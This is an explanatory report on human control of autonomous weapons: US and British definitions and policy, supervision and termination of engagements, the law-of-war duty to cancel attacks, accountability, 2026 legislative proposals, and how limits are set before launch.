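# How Human Operators Direct, Monitor and Stop Autonomous Weapons in Use

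## What an autonomous weapon is and what its operator does

An autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Armed forces have had such weapons since about 1980, mostly to shoot down missiles and aircraft that arrive too fast or in too great a number for people to deal with one by one. Human operators still set the weapon up, watch what it does, and are supposed to stop it if it goes after the wrong target. How much they can do depends on the type of weapon and how far an attack has gone.

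### The American definitions

The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To select is to identify a particular target or group of targets for attack, and an engagement is one such attack, from selection to impact. When the directive was reissued in 2023, states had no agreed international definition, and much of the debate between them used the American one, according to *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new edition shortens the 2012 edition's "human operator" to "operator" but defines an operator as a person, so the change is smaller than it appears.

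*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) counts the launcher, sensors and communications links as parts of a weapon system, along with the munition. These parts can be on separate vehicles or ships. An operator may be far from the munition and know about it only through the data link, which is the radio, satellite or cable connection between operator and weapon.

The directive also defines an operator-supervised autonomous weapon as one whose operator can step in and end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", a looser standard than preventing all damage. The weapon still counts as autonomous because it proceeds unless someone intervenes. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The Department of Defense counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as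 a specific group, but not all tanks of a given model. A weapon programmed to attack any tank of that model, wherever it finds one, is therefore autonomous.

A semi-autonomous weapon can still do a great deal by itself. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the think tank CNAS, describes the CBU-105, a bomb that US forces used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It flies to a group of vehicles that a person has chosen and releases 40 small submunitions, each of which finds and attacks a vehicle on its own. The weapon counts as semi-autonomous because a person chose the group, even though nobody decides which vehicle each submunition hits.

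A weapon's classification can depend heavily on how people use it. The directive treats homing missiles that lock on to a target only after launch as semi-autonomous, provided that crews follow tactics that make it likely that only the chosen target will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. A missile fired at a lone warship on an empty sea fits the label, but the same missile fired towards a crowded shipping lane might lock on to a ship nobody chose.

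A weapon can meet the definition without using artificial intelligence. CAPTOR, an American deep-water mine from 1979, was anchored to the seabed and used sonar to detect submarines while ignoring surface ships. It was designed to release a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine, with nobody monitoring it. The directive exempts mines, so its policy does not apply to CAPTOR, but the mine is still a clear example of what the definition describes.

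People who argue about whether autonomous weapons exist yet often use different definitions. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, describes lethal autonomous weapons as not yet in widespread development. The directive's definition includes supervised weapons, so under it navies have had autonomous weapons for more than four decades. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, finds that there is still no agreement on what the term means, and argues for updating the American definitions rather than replacing them.

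### In, on and out of the loop

A second set of terms describes the person's position relative to the "loop", the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. In the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a semi-autonomous weapon has a human "in the loop", a supervised weapon has a human "on the loop", and a weapon that needs no further intervention has a human "out of the loop".

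The spatial metaphor is not much help in hard cases. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), which is about AI systems in general, instead defines the terms by the person's causal role. A person is in the loop if the process produces no decision without their contribution, and on the loop if the process runs by default but they can change or prevent the result. This gives a simple test for weapons. If the operator does nothing and no attack follows, the operator was in the loop. If the attack goes ahead anyway, the operator was on the loop at best.

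The three positions do not form a scale from most control to least, because approving an attack and being able to stop it are separate kinds of control. Someone who fires a "fire and forget" missile at a chosen aircraft is in the loop for the decision to attack, but may have no way to call the missile back. Someone supervising an automatic gun doesn't approve its attacks but can halt it between targets.

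The on-the-loop label can also cover weapons that nobody effectively supervises. Human Rights Watch (2013) counted some weapons with a human technically on the loop as fully autonomous, because supervision can be so limited that the person is in effect out of it. For example, a weapon with a stop button would fit the label even if nobody had time to press the button. Baum and Laux give the related example of a car that brakes by itself in an emergency. The driver cannot correct the braking as it happens, but someone may be able to adjust beforehand how readily the car brakes. They call this control "anticipatory" and classify it as on-the-loop, although military usage would call the driver out of the loop. Limits set in advance are the only human control left once a weapon acts too fast or too far away for anyone to interfere.

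One weapon can move between these positions within a single mission. Crews of large air defence systems can switch to an automatic mode during raids that would otherwise overwhelm them. CNAS stresses that these systems can return quickly to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are in the same airspace. An enemy can also force a change by jamming the data link of a supervised weapon. Human control can also differ between functions of the same weapon. For example, an operator may have to approve each shot while the system searches for and tracks targets automatically.

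Readers therefore learn little from a general assurance that humans are in the loop. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries an account by Bloomberg journalists who reviewed an unpublished April 2026 revision of American targeting doctrine. The revision describes present practice as "in the loop" and anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor, a role known as being on the loop. When asked for comment, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". The official's statement and the revision can both be true, since the official was describing present practice, but readers can't tell what the statement covers without knowing which decisions count as critical.

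### Four families of weapon

Close-in defence guns protect a ship against whatever has got past its other defences. The American Phalanx, a rapid-fire 20-millimetre gun, went into production in 1978. According to the U.S. Navy, it searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and engages targets by itself, then assesses whether it has destroyed them. *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, an older Department of Defense description, adds "cease fire" to the list, so the gun also stops by itself when its sensors indicate that the engagement is over. The crew mainly decides when to let it run automatically.

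Not all newer guns belong in this class. Under the directive, a weapon that detects, tracks and aims automatically can still be semi-autonomous if an operator decides what it shoots at. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, a legal commentary, calls the Bullfrog, which the US Marine Corps selected in July 2026, a fielded autonomous weapon. It says the Bullfrog detects and tracks drones and automatically aims firearms at them, which is not enough to show that the weapon is autonomous under the directive.

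Area air defence uses missiles instead of a gun and covers a much larger space. The US Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, a combat system for warships, both date from the 1980s. Their operators work from a display of tracks. A track is the system's record of one detected object's position, speed and identity, which a person or a machine has assigned. Patriot and Aegis crews have to sort hostile tracks from friendly and civilian ones, sometimes at long range, whereas a close-in gun deals with objects already heading for the ship.

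Loitering munitions are expendable armed drones that search or wait over an area before diving on a target. The term covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The usual example of an autonomous one is Israel's Harpy, which attacks radar stations. Its crew launches it towards an area, where it circles and searches for radar emissions. It dives on a source that matches its target profile, the stored description of sensor signals that the weapon treats as a target. Many other loitering munitions are semi-autonomous because they carry a camera and a data link that let an operator choose the target.

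The United States came close to fielding a loitering weapon that would have chosen its own targets. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System could fly up to 70 miles and search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but according to CNAS, Pentagon leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, particularly when the weapon searched a larger area or for longer. A data link would have let an operator check the target, but it would also have raised the cost and given an enemy something to attack.

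The newest family is drones with terminal guidance, which is automatic steering onto a target in the last part of the flight. With the TFL-1, a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, the pilot flies a small attack drone by video and locks on to a target. The module then steers the last few hundred metres, where jamming and low altitude often break the video link. The drone is semi-autonomous by the American definition because a person picked the target, even if it finishes the attack with no connection to anyone.

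### One engagement, step by step

Military writers call the whole sequence "detect-to-engage", or the kill chain. The steps below follow a missile battery facing one approaching aircraft. The right-hand column shows what a person could do if the design and time allow.

| Step | What the system does | Where a person can act |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | A radar picks up an object | Choose which part of the sky to search |
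| Track | Software joins repeated detections into one track | Remove a false track or correct a duplicate |
| Identify | Software compares the track with target profiles and other signs, such as radio identification replies, and assigns an identity | Check the identity against other sources and change it |
| Select | Software ranks the hostile tracks and marks one for attack | Choose or approve the target; in automatic mode, veto it |
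| Fire | The launcher releases a missile | Give the order to fire, or hold fire |
| Guide | The missile steers by radar updates or by its own seeker | Abort, if the missile can receive and obey the command |
| Impact | The warhead explodes and sensors assess the result | Nothing for this missile; permit or forbid another |

A veto stops an engagement before firing, while an abort stops a weapon already in flight. Most chances to intervene are in the upper part of the table, and they depend on one another, so an operator who approves a target at the fourth step relies on the identification made at the third. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot makes a real decision, but bases it entirely on information from sensors and computers.

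The order of the steps in the table varies by weapon. Phalanx completes them all in seconds. A weapon like Harpy is launched first, then detects, identifies and selects targets in the air. CNAS uses this order to explain the difference between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. A person chooses a semi-autonomous weapon's target before activating it, whereas an autonomous weapon selects its target after a person activates it. If an autonomous loitering munition has no data link, launching it is therefore the last decision its crew can make about it. US policy permits this in principle, since it does not require a person in or on the loop throughout.

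### Guiding, monitoring, terminating

An operator has three tasks: guiding, monitoring and terminating. Guiding means telling the weapon what to do, which includes choosing its mode and search area, picking or approving targets, and giving new instructions when the situation changes. ("Terminal guidance" refers to the weapon's own steering, not to this task.) Monitoring means comparing what the weapon is doing with what its users intended, to notice when an engagement is heading for the wrong object. Terminating means ending an engagement, by veto or abort, or shutting down the function that produces engagements.

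Unlike directing or stopping a weapon, monitoring it usually changes nothing. When a supervisor watches a correct engagement and lets it proceed, the result is the same as if no one had been watching. Baum and Laux argue that such monitoring still has value because the supervisor would have corrected a faulty output. That holds only if the supervisor would have noticed the fault and could have acted on it.

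Terminating covers a wide range of powers. JURIST cites a survey by the legal scholar Amanda Musco Eklund of what writers on autonomous weapons mean by intervention. Some mean the ability to cancel, suspend or modify an attack, others require enough time to deliberate, and the strictest require direct control at all times. Two armies could therefore both promise "timely intervention" but give their operators quite different equipment.

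The operator works the weapon, while the commander authorises its use and sets its limits, such as where it may search, for how long, and whether it may fire automatically. The directive similarly distinguishes those who authorise the use of a weapon, those who direct it and those who operate it. With an air defence battery, a commander may permit automatic fire and leave an operator to watch the display. With an autonomous loitering munition, the commander's limits may determine nearly everything about its use, and the operator's work can end at launch. One person can also hold both roles.

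Both of them have to judge a machine's output, as do people who use a decision-support system, which is software that recommends targets or identifications for a person to accept or reject. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead to a commission error, in which a person acts on incorrect output, or an omission error, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. An operator who fires on a friendly jet because the display marks it as a missile has made a commission error. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's output when following it would have been better. For example, an operator who dismisses a correct warning as another false alarm may let a real missile through.

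## What doctrine and law require of operators

Military rules and the law of war both govern the people who operate autonomous weapons. Armed forces write their own directives and manuals and can revise or waive them, but the law of war binds them regardless. States wrote most of that law with gunners, pilots and infantry in mind, and no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The American directive, among the most detailed public rulebooks, mostly covers how engineers build a weapon and how the services train its crew. It contains little about what an operator must do while the weapon is running.

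### Directive 3000.09

A US Department of Defense directive requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", so it does not specify how much judgment a given weapon requires. In a 2018 working paper for UN talks in Geneva, the US government said it had deliberately chosen a flexible word because the right level of judgment varies with the weapon, the kind of warfare and even between functions of the same weapon. The paper discussed the directive's 2012 edition, but the 2023 edition keeps the phrase, so the explanation still holds.

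The weapon must complete its engagements within the timeframe, geographic area and other constraints that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing. For example, if a commander sends a loitering munition to search one valley for an hour and it finds nothing, it may not move on to the next valley without further operator input. The 2012 edition applied this rule only to time, and the 2023 edition added area and the other constraints.

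This safeguard works without anyone watching, but only for conditions that the weapon can measure. A clock and a satellite receiver can show that the hour is over or that the munition has left the valley, but not that a column of refugees has entered it. A person has to notice that, and relies on the display and controls to do so. The directive requires an interface that a trained operator can readily understand, with transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. "Status" refers to the weapon, so a display could meet the requirement while showing little of what is happening around the target. Switching off a function, such as automatic mode, also might not stop a missile launched a second earlier.

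The directive divides the work among several groups. In the table below, combatant commanders are the senior officers who run American military operations, and rules of engagement are orders about when forces may fire.

| Who | Main duties in the 2023 directive |
|---|---|
| Military services, as designers and buyers | Build in human judgment, limits and usable controls; test the weapon against a realistic, adapting enemy; obtain a legal review |
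| Military services, as trainers | Certify that operators know the weapon's capabilities and procedures; periodically review training and doctrine |
| Senior Pentagon officials | Review most new kinds of autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding |
| Combatant commanders | Use the weapon only in ways consistent with its design, testing, training and approval |
| Anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon | Take appropriate care; obey the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement |

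Only the last row applies to the operator personally, and it is the least specific. The directive does not specify a maximum number of weapons per supervisor, a minimum time for a veto, or the circumstances in which an operator must override the weapon. It leaves these matters to each system's procedures and training, which must teach operators and commanders what the weapon can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including under enemy interference.

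Supervision does have a large effect on approval. Most new autonomous weapons need the agreement of three senior officials at each of two stages. A supervised weapon can skip this review if it defends a base or a crewed vessel or vehicle against sudden or massed attack and engages only materiel (equipment, not people). Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles can skip it too. In these cases the Pentagon treats having a supervisor as a substitute for senior review. Yet the directive defines a supervised weapon by what its designers intended the operator to be able to do. The definition does not require proof that operators intervene successfully in practice, although the general rules on testing and training still apply.

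The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause does not cover the general policy on human judgment or the separate duty to conduct a legal review.

The 2023 revision also removed a safeguard. The first edition, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), prohibited semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting new targets after losing contact with their operators. The 2023 edition has no equivalent clause. A weapon designed to do this would now count as autonomous and would normally need senior review, in which officials could approve it.

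It is unclear how faithfully the department follows its own guidance. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten officials, each working on a different military AI project, some of them weapons. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's 2021 tenets for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. The sample was small, at ten of more than 300 projects, and some of those projects were at an early stage. The tenets also come from a memo, which has less force than a directive. But Directive 3000.09 requires a monitoring regime before officials approve an autonomous weapon for fielding, and the officials' answers suggest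 that teams do not always plan for one early.

### Pressure for change in 2026

President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 that orders the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, places it among moves that had worried members of Congress. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. In February and March, the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to remove contract safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance.

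The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, Formosa Deportiva's Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. That put the deadline in early September. By early December no public report of a new edition had appeared, so the 2023 text remains the one to use. The lack of a report is only weak evidence that no new edition exists, though, because the Pentagon had already changed its targeting doctrine that year without telling the public.

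Bloomberg revealed the April revision in late June. According to NDTV, its new chapter on the future of targeting states that the speed of war and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The revision calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but does not supply them. The passage is a forecast and does not authorize any unit to use a particular weapon. It does show that the officers who write targeting doctrine expect supervision to become a smaller part of the work, while other officials are rewriting the rule on human judgment.

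Members of Congress responded mostly by trying to turn the existing policy into law and make it more specific. The Senate Armed Services Committee put a framework for autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defence policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. Liang reports that it keeps "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds several requirements that bear on the operator:

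- a human operator must be able to supervise the system, and must have a way to intervene or terminate;
- fail-safe mechanisms must allow a return to manual control;
- the people in control must receive adequate monitoring data;
- the system must keep records of the data and logic behind its selection of targets.

The committee's bill would also require the Pentagon to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Records of near misses are especially useful for studying supervision, because a successful last-second veto leaves no accident to investigate. The bill nevertheless urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, and it proposes a separate command for robotic and autonomous systems that would develop doctrine.

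The House version requires the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but leaves most of the content to the department.

The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), a separate bill from Senator Adam Schiff (S. 4697), goes furthest on the operator's position. It covers weapons that use AI to generate, recommend or engage targets. Their displays would have to go well beyond the weapon's own status and report, in real time or close to it, on the quality and sufficiency of the data the system is using. The system could not widen its own targets, area or time without explicit human authorisation. If it could not stay within its limits, it would have to stop until both an operator and a commander had evaluated the problem, whereas the 2023 directive accepts input from an operator alone.

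Schiff's bill also brings back the lost-contact rule of 2012 and extends it to autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. After losing its link, such a weapon could not attack individual targets, groups or general classes of target "that have not been previously selected by an authorized human operator". This could be read as forbidding any attack on a vehicle that nobody has picked out. But because the rule mentions classes, it could also be read as allowing a weapon cut off from its crew to keep attacking enemy air defence radars if an operator had selected that class before launch.

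None of these texts appears to have become law by early December 2026. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, but the Senate had failed on 14 July to open debate on its own version. In mid-November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) still listed negotiating and passing a joint bill among Congress's unfinished tasks. Schiff introduced S. 4697 on 8 June, and it went to the Armed Services Committee. The committee instead based its framework largely on a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Any bill not enacted before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

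The Pentagon is meanwhile planning a new command for autonomous warfare. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for the command to have an initial capability by October 2027. If legislation is not passed in time, the planners suggest that the defence secretary can delegate existing powers to it. The command may therefore be shaping how units use autonomous weapons before Congress has settled what the weapons' operators must be able to do.

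### Britain, the Political Declaration and the UN text

Britain's nearest equivalent to the American directive is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. It covers AI throughout the ministry, not just in weapons. It implements a 2022 AI policy whose principles require clear human responsibility for a system, defined means of human control throughout its life, and people who adequately understand its output. The ministry must also name senior officers accountable for responsible AI in each part of the organisation.

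The 2022 British policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Under the policy, this can mean real-time supervision, or control through the operating parameters that people set for the system. The American and British standards are similar in that both vary with circumstances and let a force rely on limits set before launch, though the British policy is plainer about this.

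The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is an American initiative from 2023 that more than 50 states have endorsed. It isn't legally binding. Endorsing states agree that military AI should operate within a responsible human chain of command, and that forces should have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. They also agree to train the people who use or approve such systems to reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration is more specific on this point than the American military's own rule, Directive 3000.09, which requires training in a weapon's limitations but doesn't mention automation bias.

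States have been discussing a binding instrument under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of government experts finished three years of work on 5 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the experts agreed on a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons, affirmed that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, and included restrictions on systems that cannot comply. It also reports that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. The agreed text no longer refers to design and development, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

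Removing "design and development" affects operators because engineers decide during development whether a weapon will have a usable display and a way to stop it. A rule that covers only use can forbid a commander to launch a badly designed weapon, but it can't require engineers to build the controls an operator needs. The United States directive already requires reliability testing and explainable technology, so the cuts mostly affect the obligations states would have to each other.

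The treaty's Seventh Review Conference ended early on 21 November. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, regretted that states had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate one. Most parties to the convention supported negotiations, but they decide by consensus, so any state can block an agreement, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report. For now the UN text imposes no duties on operators or on anyone else.

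### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

The general law of war already includes a duty to stop an attack. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, as a hospital does. They must also do so when the attack can be expected to cause civilian harm excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. This duty continues after the decision to attack. If a commander lawfully approves a strike on a bridge and a bus full of civilians then drives on to it, whoever can still call off the strike has to weigh the harm again.

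The article's duties to verify targets and to choose weapons carefully fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but its clause on cancelling attacks does not specify who must act. Under Britain's 2004 manual on the law of armed conflict, the clause applies even to people who only carry out orders, so a junior operator cannot leave cancellation to the officer who approved the attack. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, however, it declared that the duty extends only to those with the "authority and practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack".

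An operator of a supervised weapon may fail either half of that British test. One operator may be able to stop a missile in flight but have orders to do so only with a superior's permission. Another may have full authority but be unable to act because the data link has failed. The pilot of a small attack drone whose video has broken up during terminal guidance is in that second position. On the British reading, neither operator would be bound at that moment, though the superior in the first case would be. A force can therefore narrow the duty through its choices of equipment and permissions, unless the law also limits those choices.

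The law requires planners to take all feasible precautions in choosing their means of attack, and "feasible" leaves room to argue that they should have picked a weapon they could recall. The law has never required every weapon to be recallable, and armies lawfully fire artillery shells, which nobody can call back. But a shell lands within a minute or two at a place someone has chosen, whereas a loitering munition may search for hours. The comparison with the shell becomes weaker as the time between the last human decision and the impact grows, because the facts can change more in that time.

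The words "becomes apparent" create a further difficulty, because nothing about civilians becomes apparent to an operator whose display shows nothing about them. Read alone, the clause would benefit a force that chose not to watch. The same article also requires "constant care" to spare civilians during military operations, which supports a duty to keep watching where that is feasible. It does not specify how often an operator must look or how good the picture must be.

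The United States signed Additional Protocol I but never ratified it, and Israel is not a party either. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law concluded that all parties to a conflict, whether or not they have joined the treaty, must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage. American lawyers have criticised the study's methods. The Pentagon's law of war manual nevertheless accepts a duty to take feasible precautions in planning and conducting attacks. It also holds that the law's obligations rest on people, so no weapon can fulfil them.

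Article 57 protects civilians and does not cover an army's own troops, so an operator who lets a battery fire on a friendly jet has not broken it. The American directive is broader, because its definition of an unintended engagement covers any person or object that commanders or operators did not mean to attack.

### Control over each attack, or command through limits

Much of the diplomatic argument is about whether a person must control each attack or may exercise control beforehand, by choosing the weapon, target profile, area and time. Campaigners use the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. Under the strictest version, an operator must understand the situation around each target and either approve the attack or be able to stop it in time. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants states to prohibit autonomous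 weapons that people cannot meaningfully control, along with any that target people.

Their main argument is that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains. Weighing civilian harm against military advantage requires those facts. A tank may be worth attacking on an open road but not beside a crowded clinic, and a commander who has authorised attacks on "tanks in this district" has not weighed either case separately.

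The American government prefers the term "judgment" to "control". Its 2018 working paper argues that an operator might control every function of a weapon yet exercise hardly any judgment, pressing a button by reflex whenever the machine recommends a strike. A commander with a day to study an area, set tight limits and choose a quiet hour may exercise much more judgment, even if the weapon later acts alone. Defenders of this position can also point out that missile salvos or jamming can make it impossible to approve each shot.

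They can also compare the weapon to a subordinate, since commanders have always controlled troops by giving them an objective, an area and rules, without approving every shot. But a soldier sent to destroy tanks can see a clinic, hold fire and report back, and has their own legal duty to do so. A munition whose target profile has no entry for clinics will do none of this, so limits set in advance have to replace both the commander's orders and the subordinate's discretion.

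The assessments required of a commander also depend on what the law counts as one attack. If activating ten munitions over an area is a single attack, the commander can assess it once, as a whole. If every engagement is a separate attack, a person would need to assess each one, or at least have had good reason to expect the same answer every time. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary but does not specify where one attack ends and the next begins.

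Some proposals combine the two positions. Horowitz and Scharre suggested in 2015 that meaningful control requires people to make informed, conscious decisions, to know enough about the target, weapon and setting to judge whether the attack is lawful, and to be properly trained and use a tested weapon. A commander could meet all these conditions before launch if the surroundings were simple enough. The ICRC has asked for limits on targets, duration, area and scale, and for effective supervision and timely deactivation. It wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, since limits do little good if nobody can foresee how a weapon will behave within them.

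The disagreement is therefore partly about facts, chiefly how stable the surroundings are and how reliably the weapon keeps to its limits. Control beforehand can be enough for a munition that searches empty sea for twenty minutes, but it is hard to defend for one that searches a city for six hours, because no commander can foresee who will be near each target. The case for requiring approval of every attack also depends on facts, since approval protects civilians only if the person giving it has the time, the information and the willingness to refuse. The UN experts wrote "control and judgment" into their text, so each side can point to the word it prefers. But they also dropped predictability and reliability, which a commander has to be sure of when no one will be watching the weapon.

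### Who answers for a wrong override or a missed one

An operator can go wrong by overriding the system or by leaving it alone. Suppose a ship's operator vetoes an engagement because the track looks like an airliner, and it turns out to be a missile that kills part of the crew. The law of war has no offence of failing to attack, so this is a matter for the navy's own discipline. Now suppose the system correctly identifies an airliner, but the operator changes the identification to "hostile" and fires. The operator decided to attack and must answer for it under Article 57 and military law. If instead the system wrongly marks the airliner as hostile, and the operator has time to stop the engagement but does nothing, the Article 57 duty to cancel an attack applies if the error had become apparent.

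An operator can break a duty without committing a war crime. In general, the International Criminal Court can convict only people who acted with intent and knowledge. An operator who recognised the airliner and deliberately let the missile go could meet that standard, but one who was tired, distracted or too trusting of the display almost certainly would not. National military law also covers less serious faults. American service members, for example, can be punished for dereliction when they neglect a duty through carelessness. The state is responsible for the acts of its armed forces and may owe compensation, whether or not the operator is punished.

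Commanders are responsible for crimes by subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. Human Rights Watch has long argued that this doctrine fails for autonomous weapons because a machine cannot commit a crime. One reply is that the doctrine is unnecessary because a commander who sends a weapon into a crowded area is directly responsible for that decision, as for any other choice of weapon. Direct responsibility works well for reckless launches, but it does not help when the designers, the commander and the operator each acted reasonably and the weapon still struck the wrong target. The same gap exists with a conventional bomb that malfunctions, but a weapon that selects its own targets has more ways to go wrong without anyone being clearly at fault.

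Lawyers judge a commander or operator by the information reasonably available at the time. An investigator therefore has to know what was on the screen, when it appeared and what the operator did next. The 2023 directive requires technology that relevant personnel can audit, but it does not require a specific log of the operator's actions. Schiff's bill would require records of target selection data, the system's decision logic and the operator's actions, in enough detail for a later review. Such records could also protect operators by showing that a warning never reached them or arrived too late to act on.

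Schiff's bill would also settle in advance who is accountable. It would require the Secretary of Defense to ensure that each engagement or class of engagements has a "designated commander", however much AI contributed. The bill defines that person as the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with operational or administrative authority over the weapon. This would make it hard to put all the blame on a junior operator. But a general who had never seen the display and could not have stopped the attack could be held accountable, even if an officer several ranks below had chosen the search area or launched the weapon knowing that its data link was unreliable.

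## Setting limits before launch

Once an autonomous weapon is running, its behaviour depends largely on the limits people set earlier on what it may attack, where, for how long and how many times. The commander normally decides these limits, and the operator enters them.

### What people can set

The target profile determines which objects the weapon will attack. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the Red Cross, lists traits a profile can use, including heat, weight, speed, electromagnetic signals and camera images. Engineers usually write the profiles, and crews choose among them. A narrow profile, such as the signal of one model of air defence radar, matches few civilian objects, while a broad one such as "lorry" matches many. Even a narrow profile covers only physical traits.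 An object can gain or lose legal protection as soon as its use changes, as Boulanin and colleagues point out, though its shape and heat may stay the same.

Autonomous weapons search areas of very different sizes. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, describes an artillery shell called Sense and Destroy Armor, which American forces fired in Iraq in 2003. Each shell released two parachute-borne submunitions that scanned a patch of ground about 150 metres across for vehicles. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, which the Pentagon declined to field, had an engine so it could stay in the air and search a much broader area.

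The older the commander's information, the larger the area often has to be. In the 1980s, US Navy crews could fire an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile towards the estimated position of a ship beyond the horizon. When the missile arrived, it switched on its radar and searched for the ship. A ship moving at 30 knots can be anywhere within 15 nautical miles of its last known position after half an hour. After an hour, the radius has doubled and the area is four times as large. A commander with old information must therefore accept either a large search area or a high risk of missing the target.

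A time limit reduces the chance that the situation will change while the weapon searches. Fuel or battery life sets an outer limit, and the commander can choose a shorter one. A cap on the number of engagements limits the damage from a repeated fault. A loitering munition can attack only once, but thirty of them with the same faulty profile could make thirty wrong attacks. An air defence battery can keep firing until it runs out of missiles, unless a cap makes it stop and wait for a person.

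No-strike zones mark places that the weapon must not attack, such as hospitals, schools and areas where civilians are likely to be. They depend on a map drawn beforehand, so they can protect a hospital but not an ambulance on the road. The crew also needs to know whether the weapon will shut down, return or destroy itself when it reaches one of its limits. A munition that returns may carry a live warhead back over friendly troops, and one that destroys itself must do so where it won't hurt anyone.

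Deveraux wants military staffs to make these choices with a checklist covering flight paths, engagement areas and the longest time the weapon may operate without human contact. Staffs would also adjust the permitted targets for each phase of an operation and state why the situation calls for an autonomous weapon, for example because communications are poor. The American directive already requires weapons to stay within the time and area their users intended, but it gives no method for setting those limits.

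### "Weapons hold", "tight" and "free"

An air defence battery guards a fixed area of airspace, so its limits mostly concern which tracks it may fire at. The officer in charge of air defence for the theatre, or a subordinate with delegated authority, declares a "weapons control status" for a particular area and time. The table follows the definitions in the US Army's *Short-Range Air Defense Operations* (2022).

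| Status | Track identified as hostile | Unidentified track |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Fire only in self-defence or on a higher authority's order | Fire only in self-defence or on a higher authority's order |
| Weapons tight (the normal status) | May fire | Do not fire, except in self-defence |
| Weapons free | May fire | May fire |

"Weapons tight" and "weapons free" differ in how operators treat an aircraft they cannot identify. An airliner with a broken transponder is safe under "weapons tight" unless someone wrongly identifies it as hostile, but under "weapons free" it is at risk until someone positively identifies it as friendly. A commander therefore has good reason to keep "weapons free" for airspace that friendly and civilian aircraft have left.

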